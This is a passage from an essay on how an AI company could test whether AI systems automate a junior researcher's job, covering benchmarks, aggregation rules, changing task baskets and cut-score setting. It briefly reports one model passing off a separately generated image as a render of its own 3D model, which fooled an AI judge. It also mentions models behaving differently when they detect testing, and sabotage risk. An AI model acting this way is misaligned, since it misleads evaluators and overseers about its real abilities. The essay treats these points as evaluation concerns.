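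The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. Rater error therefore explains part of the rejection rate. METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent counted as 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

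The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* describes the same gap in terms of time. The 50 percent time horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8 minutes when the standard was a maintainer's approval. But the newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do.

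Automated tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail. The score then partly measures whether a solution matches one developer's approach, which contaminates the criterion.

The share of AI code that people merge in practice can overstate how well AI would do the job. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, had merged 71 percent of 33,596 contributions from AI agents. This is higher than METR's results would suggest, but the developers chose the tasks and could discard bad work before submitting it. They also often approved their own submissions. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same user submitted and merged 78 percent of the merged AI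 contributions, compared with 58 percent of the human ones.

Merged code doesn't always do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software run faster. Only 18 met the study's standard, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse.

The time people save is also hard to measure. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to join because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. These may well have been the developers who gained most from AI, so the new data probably understate its benefit.

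For the imaginary company, a reasonable criterion is the share of projects whose results the team still relies on three months later, together with the human time spent on corrections. These data take longer to collect than merge counts, but they are a closer measure of whether projects are completed "to the team's usual standard", as the specification requires.

### Whole projects and benchmark tasks

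The Remote Labor Index uses a strict criterion of this kind. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or analysing data, along with the client's instructions and files. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

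The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

These figures are much lower than one would expect from benchmark results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The same model completed only 4.2 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects.

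One explanation is that a single failed task can make a whole project fail. If every project has ten essential parts, an agent that gets 69 percent of the parts right will complete about 2.5 percent of its projects. An agent that gets 83 percent right will complete about 16 percent, roughly six times as many, and one that gets 93 percent right will complete nearly half. So neither a low automation rate nor a high benchmark score is good evidence of how far a system is from the threshold.

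The kind of work also matters. METR's tasks are mostly programming, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve 3D models, video or sound. METR's measure also depends on the assumption that work is harder for AI when it takes people longer. That holds fairly well for programming, but in the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The index doesn't cover AI research, so its percentages are not estimates of the share of a junior researcher's projects that AI could complete.

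How much two models differ also depends on the criterion. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers had to return to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports a study by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the share of developers' work that was merged barely changed. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

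Both results could be right. Developers with a weaker model may give it easier tasks or correct more of its code before submitting it, which would keep the merge rate steady. Because the merge rate measures a person and a model working together, the index, which measures the model alone, is more relevant to a threshold about automating a job. The company also needs to count the human corrections, which don't show up in the merge rate.

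### Best efforts and ordinary work

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared two measures of how fast supermarket cashiers worked. Electronic tills recorded their normal speed over several weeks, and a short test recorded how fast they could process a standard set of groceries when asked to do their best. Both measures were reliable, but the correlation between them was at most about 0.3. A 2012 review of later studies found an average correlation of about 0.4 across all kinds of jobs.

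Psychologists distinguish between typical and maximum performance. People perform at their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept that they should try hard, and only have to keep up the effort briefly. These conditions hold in nearly every hiring test but in very few jobs.

AI systems don't get bored, but a test can still measure their maximum performance rather than their typical performance. The Remote Labor Index gave each agent up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate AI critic reviewed the work and sent it back until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. These conditions are sensible for testing what a model can do, but an employee who types a quick request will often get worse work.

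Repeated attempts also make a large difference. A system that succeeds half the time will produce at least one good result in four independent attempts 94 percent of the time, so its score is 94 percent if the test counts the best of four. On the job, someone or something has to recognise the good result. If software can do that, the company can get the same success rate. If a supervisor has to read all four, the reading time counts as supervision.

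OpenAI treats a capability test as a lower bound, but METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because agents rarely do as well in real settings. These positions are compatible, since a test can underestimate what a model could do under the best conditions and still overestimate what it will do in ordinary work.

The imaginary company's specification allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the hire, so the company should run the test with the setup and budget it would use for six months of work within that limit. It should repeat some items with the system's default settings to see how much the results depend on the extra effort. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so some items should look like ordinary requests.

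### Scores that follow the exercise

An assessment centre is a set of exercises, such as holding a group discussion or sorting a tray of urgent paperwork, in which trained observers rate candidates on abilities like leadership and planning. If the ratings measure those abilities, a candidate who is rated highly on planning in one exercise should usually be rated highly on it in the others.

In 1982 Paul Sackett and George Dreher compared ratings of people's abilities across exercises at three organisations. In one of them, ratings of the same ability in different exercises were almost unrelated, while ratings of different abilities in the same exercise correlated at more than 0.6. The observers had mostly recorded how well each person did in each exercise. Many later studies found the same pattern.

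An assessor could easily repeat the mistake with AI. In this invented example, judges rate a system out of ten on two abilities:

| Exercise | Planning | Checking results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a training script | 8 | 8 |
| Comparing two conflicting papers | 4 | 5 |
| Watching a training run | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The rows show that the system plans well when fixing scripts and badly when comparing papers, so reporting a score of 6.3 for planning would wrongly suggest that it plans moderately well in general. The company should therefore report results by exercise, and draw conclusions about general qualities such as "research judgement" only if the ratings for that quality agree across several very different exercises.

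Psychologists have argued about whether the exercise effect is an error. Some think people behave differently in different situations and the observers recorded this correctly. Assessment centres still predict job performance, with a corrected correlation of 0.29 in Sackett and colleagues' review. The exercises can be useful samples of the job even if the ability labels mean little.

### Validity that changes over time

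A test that predicts performance in the first month may predict it poorly a year later. In 1990 Charles Hulin and colleagues reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that the correlations usually fell as the interval grew. Gerald Barrett and colleagues disputed how far this applied to job performance.

The change can also go the other way. A 1986 study of airline reservation agents by Robert Helmreich and colleagues found that motivation to achieve was unrelated to performance just after training but predicted it several months later. They called this the honeymoon effect, because nearly everyone tries hard in a new job. An AI system's performance may also change after the first few days of a long project, when it has to keep track of earlier decisions and recover from its own mistakes. Six-hour test items can't reveal this, so the company should include a few projects that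 last several weeks.

AI tests have a further problem, because the candidates themselves change with each generation. The Center for AI Safety found this when it tried to replace the human judges of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models was about the same as the human judges' 3.3 percent. It then used the same judge on two newer models:

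| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but overestimated the newer ones by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 supplied a crude 3D model and an attractive picture it had made separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

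A test can also become less valid when developers train models to do well on that kind of test. METR warned in 2025 that if companies optimise for automated tests, scores may rise without a matching gain in productivity. Evidence that a test predicted how useful last year's models were therefore doesn't show that it will do so for new ones. The company should have people recheck a sample of the results for each new generation of models, even if the automated scores were accurate before.

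### Skills that go together in people

The most serious objection to testing AI with methods designed for people concerns the skills that a test leaves out. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test usually do better than average on others, as psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. An employer who tests a few skills can therefore expect a strong candidate to have many of the others. The link is far from perfect, since work samples and tests of general ability correlate at only 0.32 in Roth and colleagues' data.

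The same pattern may not hold for a machine. Psychologists would call this a question of measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying ability get the same scores, on average, in both groups. A mathematics test full of long written problems may not be invariant between native speakers and people still learning the language, because a learner with equal mathematical ability will score lower. With AI the error can go in the opposite direction, because a model that has seen thousands of similar questions may score far above a person with the same research ability.

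AI abilities correlate with one another. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that one general factor explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. He also found a second pattern, which he called "Claudiness", in which some models were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

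These correlations don't answer the objection. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at everything, which is enough to make scores rise together. The correlations show that a better model is usually better across the board, but an assessor needs to know whether a model with a human-level score on one test is at a human level on other tasks. An invented example shows the difference:

| Quiz score | Projects completed by people with this score | Projects completed by AI systems with this score |
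|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 5% |
| 60 | 55% | 15% |
| 80 | 70% | 25% |

The quiz ranks people and AI systems perfectly within each group, but an AI system that scores 80 completes fewer projects than a person who scores 40. An assessor who used the human results to interpret the AI system's score would expect it to complete 70 percent of its projects, nearly three times the share it actually completes.

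A test that samples the job broadly relies much less on the assumption that one skill implies another, because it covers the tasks directly. Suppose the weakest acceptable junior researcher does 75 percent of all tasks to the required standard. An AI system passes 90 percent of the items on a test that represents 60 percent of the work, and nobody knows how it would do on the other 40 percent. It has shown success on 54 percent of the work (0.9 × 60). Its total could be anywhere from 54 percent, if it failed all the untested work, to 94 percent, if it did all of it, so the test can't settle whether it matches the junior's 75 percent.

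If the test represented 90 percent of the work instead, the same pass rate would put the total between 81 and 91 percent. The system would score above the junior's 75 percent even if it failed everything the test left out. The calculation ignores sampling error, which would widen both ranges, but it makes no assumption about which skills go together.

The random month of junior researchers' tasks has this breadth, because it includes work that nobody would have thought to put in a test. It will still miss rare events and small errors that build up over six months, so the company also needs a few long projects and test items on rare situations.

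## Combining the results while the job itself changes

Tests of the kind described so far give a success rate for each part of the job, but the threshold requires a single decision about the whole. Suppose the imaginary company has these (invented) results for five groups of tasks:

| Task group | Share of a junior's time | AI system succeeds | Weakest acceptable junior succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
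| Writing and fixing code | 40% | 95% | 94% |
| Running experiments | 25% | 80% | 95% |
| Analysing results | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Deciding what to do next | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| Writing up and explaining | 10% | 70% | 95% |

The system looks either three-quarters of the way to automating the job or nowhere near it, depending on how the company combines the five rates.

### Four rules for the same results

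In the formulas, *w* is a group's share of time, *s* is the AI's success rate in that group, and *p* is AI's share of all the work.

| Rule | Formula | Result | What "automating the job" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted average | sum of *w* × *s* | 76% | Taking over most of the working hours |
| Minimum for every group | every *s* at least 90% | Fails: one group of five passes | Leaving no part of the job to a human |
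| Whole projects | *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅ | 6% | Finishing projects alone |
| Limit on the speed-up | 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) | 4.2 times | Removing people as the constraint on speed |

The average is 0.40 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 70 = 76 percent. It is useful for planning how many people to hire. Psychologists call this kind of average a compensatory rule, because strength in one group makes up for weakness in another. If the system never decided correctly what to do next, its average would fall only from 76 to 74 percent.

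Setting a minimum for every group prevents this and is closest to the literal meaning of "fully automate". But if the minimum is 90 percent, the junior in the table fails too, with 85 percent on deciding what to do next. The company chose to keep the junior, so a fairer minimum is the junior's own rate in each group. The system still passes only on code under that minimum.

The third rule applies if every project needs all five kinds of work and one failure ruins it. Multiplying the rates gives 6 percent for the system and 65 percent for the junior, assuming that failures are independent. If the system's failures all fall on the same difficult projects, it could complete up to 20 percent of projects, its rate in the weakest group. If they are spread out as widely as possible, it could complete none. Under this rule the system is at about a tenth of the junior's level, compared with about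 four-fifths under the average.

The fourth rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe the limits of running programs on many processors. If AI did 76 percent of the work instantly, people would still need 24 percent of the original time for the rest, so the work could go at most about 4.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.24). This is the relevant rule if the concern is a feedback loop in AI research. This limit is generous because it assumes that people know in advance which 76 percent of the work AI will complete successfully. If checking AI's work takes a tenth of the time that work used to take, the limit drops to about 3.2.

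The limit also rises steeply as the last tasks are automated, because halving the remaining human work doubles the possible speed. It is 4.2 times with 76 percent of the work automated, 8.3 with 88 percent and 16.7 with 94 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that this will push companies into handing over the last human tasks, since the fewer that remain, the more speed companies lose by keeping each one.

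The imaginary company wants to know whether the system could complete as large a share of projects as the junior, so the project rule comes closest to its specification. The company should still measure completion on whole projects where it can, because multiplication doesn't account for mistakes that the system notices and repairs. Whichever rule it uses, it should choose the rule before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick the 6 percent figure to avoid new safeguards or the 76 percent figure to impress investors.

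### Weights by time, frequency and importance

The average above weights each group by time. Job analysts also weight tasks by how often they come up or by how much they matter, and each choice gives a different score. The frequencies and importance ratings below are invented too.

| Task group | Share of time | Occasions per 100 | Importance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40% | 50 | 3 |
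| Running experiments | 25% | 20 | 3 |
| Analysing results | 15% | 10 | 4 |
| Deciding what to do next | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Writing up and explaining | 10% | 15 | 3 |
| **AI system's weighted average** | **76%** | **81%** | **60%** |

Work diaries are the most direct way to measure time spent on tasks. When a job has hundreds of tasks, analysts more often ask job holders for relative ratings. In the US Air Force's large task inventories, for example, people rated on a nine-point scale how much time they spent on each task compared with their other tasks. The analyst then divided each rating by the person's total. If a researcher rates the five groups 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2, the total is 20, and dividing each rating by 20 gives the shares in the table. This calculation is accurate only if a rating of 8 means four times as much time as a 2, and people may not use the scale that way.

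O\*NET asks people in each occupation how often they do a task, on a seven-step scale from once a year or less to hourly or more. It asks about importance separately, on a five-point scale. Frequency alone is a poor weight for research tasks, because it counts one two-minute reply to a colleague as much as one two-week analysis. It is mainly useful for calculating the time spent on a task, by multiplying how often the task comes up by how long it takes.

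Importance ratings are the hardest to interpret, because people can mean several things by importance. In 1989 Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine found that job holders' judgements of a task's overall importance depended more on how serious a mistake would be and how hard the task was to learn than on how long it took. The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. A task rated 5 counts for less than twice as much as one rated 3, but a wrong decision about what to do next might waste three months, while a bug might waste an afternoon.

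Time is the right weight for questions about speed and staffing, and splitting a task into pieces does not change its total weight. To judge the risk of sabotage, the company should look at importance, and preferably examine the highest-rated tasks one by one. A system whose tasks account for only 2 percent of working time could do great harm if those tasks include approving the data for a large training run.

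### The Economic Index's measure of job coverage

*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a weighted average of this kind for the whole US economy. It calculates "effective AI coverage", an estimate of the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully, by multiplying Claude's success rate on each O\*NET task by a weight and adding up the results. The weight combines an estimate of the hours a task takes with O\*NET's survey data on how often people do it. The report's introduction describes this weight as the importance of each task, but the method does not use O\*NET's importance ratings, so a critical task that is short and rare counts for very little.

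The weights greatly change the ranking of jobs. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, or 22 percent, appear in the Claude conversations that Anthropic studied. But one of the two is reading and entering data from documents, which takes up most of their day and which Claude does well, so their effective coverage is among the highest of any occupation. Microbiologists fall in the ranking because, although half of their tasks appear in the data, the hands-on laboratory work that takes most of their time does not.

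The success rates come from conversations in November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 was released, and are now far too low. They also have the selection problem described earlier, because users chose what to bring to Claude. The method will stay useful for longer than these numbers, and it would work for a research job if a company replaced the conversations with a random sample of tasks.

Anthropic itself has used more than one counting rule. A measure it published in March 2026 ignores success rates and is based on how people use Claude. A task counts fully if people hand it over and half if they work on it with Claude, and the job's score is the average across tasks, weighted by time. Under that rule, the job of a researcher who works with Claude on every task is 50 percent exposed, even if none of those tasks could go ahead without the researcher.

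The Economic Index report also shows how much the combining rule matters when the data stay the same. Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up each task, then combined the tasks in an occupation with this formula:

speed-up of the job = (sum of *w* × *v*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *v* is the speed-up of one task, and *σ* describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The middle column gives the result for a job with two tasks that take equal time, when AI makes one of them four times as fast. The last column gives Anthropic's estimate of the extra annual growth in US labour productivity over a decade.

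| Value of *σ* | Speed-up of the two-task job | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5: the tasks need each other | 1.6 times | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
| 1: in between | 2 times | 1.8 points |
| 1.5: workers can shift to the faster task | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.6 points |

At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, and its limit is a weighted geometric mean. At 0.5, the formula reduces to adding up the time each task takes, which is Amdahl's law for tasks that become faster but not instant. The top and bottom rows use the same conversations and task speed-ups, but their estimated benefits to the economy differ about threefold. Multiplying the time savings by success rates also lowers the middle estimate, to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

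Research probably belongs near the top of the table. A team cannot make up for a lack of good analysis by writing more code, so a company that reports an average should also report its slowest tasks.

### What a company-wide share can hide

Averaging across projects causes a similar problem to averaging across tasks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that it can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Amdahl's law shows how much one such line can matter.

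Suppose a company has ten equally large lines of research. AI does 70 percent of the work in nine of them and all of the work in the tenth, which is research on making model-training code run faster. The average is 73 percent, so Amdahl's law would limit the whole company's speedup to about 3.7 times. The limit for each of the nine lines is about 3.3 times. In the tenth, human time no longer limits the work, which can go as fast as computing power allows. If slow training code is currently the company's main constraint, the tenth line matters far more than the 73 percent average.

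The company should calculate each rule for every line of research and publish the highest result beside the average. The company also chooses how many lines to divide the research into, and a broad enough line will always contain something that a person does. A practical test for a line is whether its output goes directly into the next model.

### A fixed basket and an updated one

All of these rules take the job's time shares as given. In practice people stop doing the work that AI takes over and fill the time with something else. Here is a simple case with 100 hours of a team's time:

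| Work | Hours in 2025 | Hours now | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Supervising agents | 0 | 50 | No |
| Setting direction | 40 | 40 | No |
| **Share of the job AI can do** | **60%** | **10%** | |

The team still writes a little code, perhaps out of habit. Both percentages are correct. AI can do 60 percent of the job as it was in 2025 and 10 percent of the job as it is today.

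Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. A Laspeyres index tracks the cost of the basket of goods that people bought in a base year, and a Paasche index uses the basket they buy now. If the price of coffee doubles, many people switch to tea, so the old basket contains too much coffee and overstates the rise in their cost of living. Researchers similarly move away from whatever AI does, so their old basket of tasks contains more automated work than the new one. The two indexes usually differ only slightly from one year to the next for consumer prices, but here they differ by 50 points because half of the working week has changed.

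The company needs the fixed basket for a threshold that refers to a job at a fixed date. But this basket leaves out new work. AI could do 100 percent of the work in the 2025 basket while the company still depended on people for 50 hours of supervision that did not exist in 2025.

The updated basket includes the supervision, so it is the right one for finding out what the company still needs people to do. On its own, it would be a badly misleading measure of progress. If AI did 99 percent of a company's research, the staff would spend all their time on the remaining 1 percent, and automation measured with a basket based on their hours would be zero. The figure can even fall as AI improves, as it does in the table.

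Price statisticians sometimes combine the two indexes by taking the square root of their product. Here that would give 24 percent, which is not the share for any job that anyone has held. It is better to publish the two figures side by side.

Neither measure includes how much work the team gets done, and the specification's limit on supervision depends on that. If the team produces the same amount of code as before, AI has saved no human time, because 60 hours of coding have become 10 hours of coding and 50 of supervision. If the team produces five times as much, the old amount of code now takes 12 hours of human time instead of 60. A company should therefore also record human hours per finished project.

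Keeping a basket of tasks fixed takes care, because the work can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the value of the typical task by comparing it with freelance job adverts. The estimated value rose by about 25 percent over those seven months, in almost every kind of work. "Fixes a bug" may therefore describe a harder task now than it did a year ago. Price statisticians have the same difficulty when a new phone costs as much as the old one but does more.

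The remedy is to store real examples, each with its original instructions, files and an acceptable result, and to run new models on them. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI proposes a similar method, which is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work and test AI on them at intervals. Epoch AI accepts some loss of rigour in exchange for realistic tasks.

Anthropic built its automation index on a basket of tasks from July 2026, when supervising agents was already a large part of the work. The index can track changes from then on, but it can't be used to measure how much of the job as it stood on 1 January 2025 has been automated. A company that replaces an old basket should rate both baskets in the same month, so that readers can tell how much of any change in the results comes from the change of basket.

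### How research jobs are changing at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly a research job can change. It draws on personnel files, records of AI use, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

Juniors made up 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the junior share hardly changed outside the technical departments. A general preference for experienced people therefore doesn't explain the drop. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

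The share of juniors among technical staff could have fallen from 21 to 14 percent without AI having automated the entry-level job. The company tripled in size within a year, so if its technical staff grew at the same rate, the number of juniors about doubled. Managers may also have based their hiring on the expectation that AI would soon do the work. The finding is stronger evidence that the company is losing the entry-level job as a point of comparison. A company that hires few juniors will soon have nobody whose performance can set the standard for "entry-level", so it should collect juniors' test results and work records while it still can.

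By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and 19 hours in the research departments. That would put the agents' share of all hours at 86 percent overall and 95 percent in research, yet Anthropic rated AI as leading only 26 percent of its model development that month. The gap arises partly because the study adds together the hours of all the smaller agents that one agent starts, so ten of them running for an hour count as ten hours. An hour of agent time also may not produce as much as an hour of human work. Because the ratio measures activity, it doesn't belong in any of the four rules.

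The new work is mostly oversight. Agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10 to 22 percent of staff's sessions with Claude. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists some of the tasks: writing specifications for runs with many agents, reviewing agents' performance, setting one agent to check another's output, and building an agent to sort other agents' requests. Few of these would have appeared in a 2024 task inventory.

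People can no longer do much of the checking one might expect of them. An engineer or researcher reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. Low supervision time in the specification may therefore mean that the agents need little correction, or that nobody is reading their work.

The 22 percent is a share of sessions with Claude, not of working hours, and it comes from an automatic classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries, so it can't go straight into a basket of hours. It also leaves out meetings. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Work diaries would record the hours spent both in meetings and working with Claude.

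Output has grown too. Park reports that code changes per engineer have risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and that people delete or undo the agents' code no more often than their own. Code changes are a crude measure, since an agent may split the same work into more of them. But a rise this large suggests that engineers now supervise far more work than they used to do by hand.

Some of that work is new. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. This work included making interactive charts, writing extra documentation, and exploring ideas that would have taken too long by hand. In a separate analysis, 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks were small repairs of the kind people usually put off.

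Work that people would not have done without AI raises AI's share of the updated basket, even though it replaces nothing a person used to do. A fixed basket leaves this extra work out automatically. The staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work. If 27 percent of that Claude-assisted work was extra, it took up about 16 of every 100 hours. Claude was involved in about 43 of the other 84 hours, or 51 percent. The correction is only eight points, and it depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. It could be much larger now that agents do so much more.

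Companies outside the AI industry report a milder version of the same change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles.

### Strategic job analysis

If the job keeps changing, a company might try to analyse what the job will become. Benjamin Schneider and Andrea Konz proposed a method for this in 1989, called strategic job analysis. They argued that employers hire and train people for future work, which ordinary job analysis doesn't describe.

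The method begins with an ordinary analysis of the current tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. The analyst then brings together people who know the job and people who know where the organisation is heading, such as senior managers and technical specialists. They discuss what is likely to change, including technology, competitors and the law. They then rate the tasks and skills again, as they expect them to be in a few years. The differences between the two sets of ratings show what to hire and train for.

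An AI company could use a forecast of how the job will change to decide which tests to build. If a panel expects researchers to spend 60 percent of their time supervising agents by the end of 2027, the company should start writing test items for supervision now, because good items take months to develop.

Using the forecast for the threshold call itself would be wrong. Nobody has done the future job, so there are no diaries or job holders to check the list against. Agreement within the panel is weak evidence, since its members probably read the same news and work for the same managers. Some may also have a stake in the answer. A panel that expects researchers to spend nearly all their time on "setting vision" has described a job that AI can't do, and a company could use that description to argue that the threshold is still far away.

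The method also depends on the job changing slowly enough to forecast. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, some engineers said it was "hard to say" what their roles would look like in a few years. Wilmers and colleagues quote an employee who said AI's effect on one kind of engineer "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

Removing the tasks AI does from a job's current task list is not a forecast of how the job will change. The Economic Index report tried this for many occupations and found that the remaining work usually required less education. Technical writers, for example, would no longer analyse new developments in their field but would still draw sketches. Yet hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Removing tasks from the old list could not have predicted this, because much of what the staff now do was not on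 it.

A company that makes forecasts can at least check their accuracy. Each panel member separately writes down the share of time they expect each task group to take in six months, and the company later compares these forecasts with diaries from that date. If the panel's average forecast for supervision is 35 percent and the diaries show 50, the panel has underestimated the change by 15 percentage points in half a year. The company should not then base its test plans on a three-year forecast from the same people.

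## Setting the standard and making the call

However a company combines its results, it has to decide whether a figure such as "64 percent of projects completed" is enough. Testing specialists call the lowest result that meets the standard a cut score. Exams often use a round figure such as 70 percent, but 70 percent on an easy test may be a worse result than 40 percent on a hard one. The cut score should depend on how a barely acceptable candidate would do on the test in question.

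### The Angoff method

The psychologist William Angoff described a way to estimate this in 1971, and examiners for many professional licences use versions of it. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely acceptable candidate is like. For each item, every expert then imagines 100 such candidates and estimates how many would succeed. The average of all the estimates is the cut score.

At the imaginary company, the barely acceptable candidate is the weakest junior researcher that the model-training team kept. Because the specification is about completing projects, the test items here are short projects, which a candidate either completes to the team's standard or doesn't. Four supervisors give these (invented) estimates for five of them, in percent:

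| Research task | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken training script | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Reproduce a result from a paper | 70 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Find out why two test runs disagree | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Decide whether to stop a training run, and justify it | 55 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| Write up a finding so that another team can use it | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
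| **Average** | **71** | **73** | **63** | **73** | **70** |

The cut is 70 percent. Supervisor C's estimates are lower than the others' on almost every task, perhaps because C has a weaker junior in mind. Panels usually discuss such differences and then rate the items again. The company should keep the ratings from both rounds, as with the automation ratings.

Experts find these estimates hard to make. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 science teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a familiar test. The teachers were not very accurate for the class as a whole, and were worse for the borderline pupils. A common remedy is to show the panel some real results between the two rounds. The company has such results because its juniors have taken the test. It can't use the weakest junior's score as the cut, because the company split the items among 12 people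 and that junior attempted only a few of them.

An Angoff cut is normally a single average. If the company's combining rule has a minimum for each kind of work, the panel has to set a separate cut for each kind.

### Measurement error

Suppose the full test has 60 short projects and the panel's average for all of them is again 70 percent. A candidate then needs to complete 42 to pass. Two kinds of error affect a result near that cutoff.

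One comes from the panel, since four other supervisors would have produced a slightly different cut. The four averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, which gives the cut a standard error of 2.4 points (4.8 ÷ √4). The other comes from the choice of projects. A system that would complete 70 percent of all such projects might do better or worse on these 60, with a standard error of 5.9 points:

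√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) = 0.059

Together they come to about 6.4 points (√(2.4² + 5.9²)). If a system completes 64 percent of the projects, the best estimate is that it falls six points below the standard, but there is still about a 17 percent chance that it meets the standard, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and the company has no other evidence.

### What each mistake costs

Whether 17 percent is high enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes: a false alarm, which brings in the safeguards too early, and a miss, which brings them in too late. Acting is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the system meets the standard is greater than

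1 ÷ (1 + cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million, and a miss has a 5 percent chance of causing $3.6 billion of damage. The expected cost of a miss is $180 million, nine times that of a false alarm, so the company should act at any probability above 10 percent. With a standard error of 6.4 points, the cut moves like this:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Cut score |
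|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 70% |
| 4 times | 20% | 65% |
| 9 times | 10% | 62% |
| 99 times | 1% | 55% |

A medical board that is unsure of its exam raises the passing score, because letting an incompetent doctor practise is worse than making a competent one retake it. When "passing" means that an AI system triggers safeguards, being cautious means lowering the score instead.

The lower cut causes more false alarms. At 62 percent, a system whose true rate is 60 percent, well below the standard, would trigger the safeguards about one time in three. A company that finds these false alarms too expensive can pay for a longer test. With 240 projects, the combined standard error falls to 3.8 points, and the cut for a ratio of nine rises to 65 percent.

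How much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm is a value judgement, and a panel of research supervisors has no special expertise in making it. Much of the damage from a miss might also fall on people outside the company. The company should therefore fix the relative weight before it sees any results, and make it public.

### Staff surveys as expert panels

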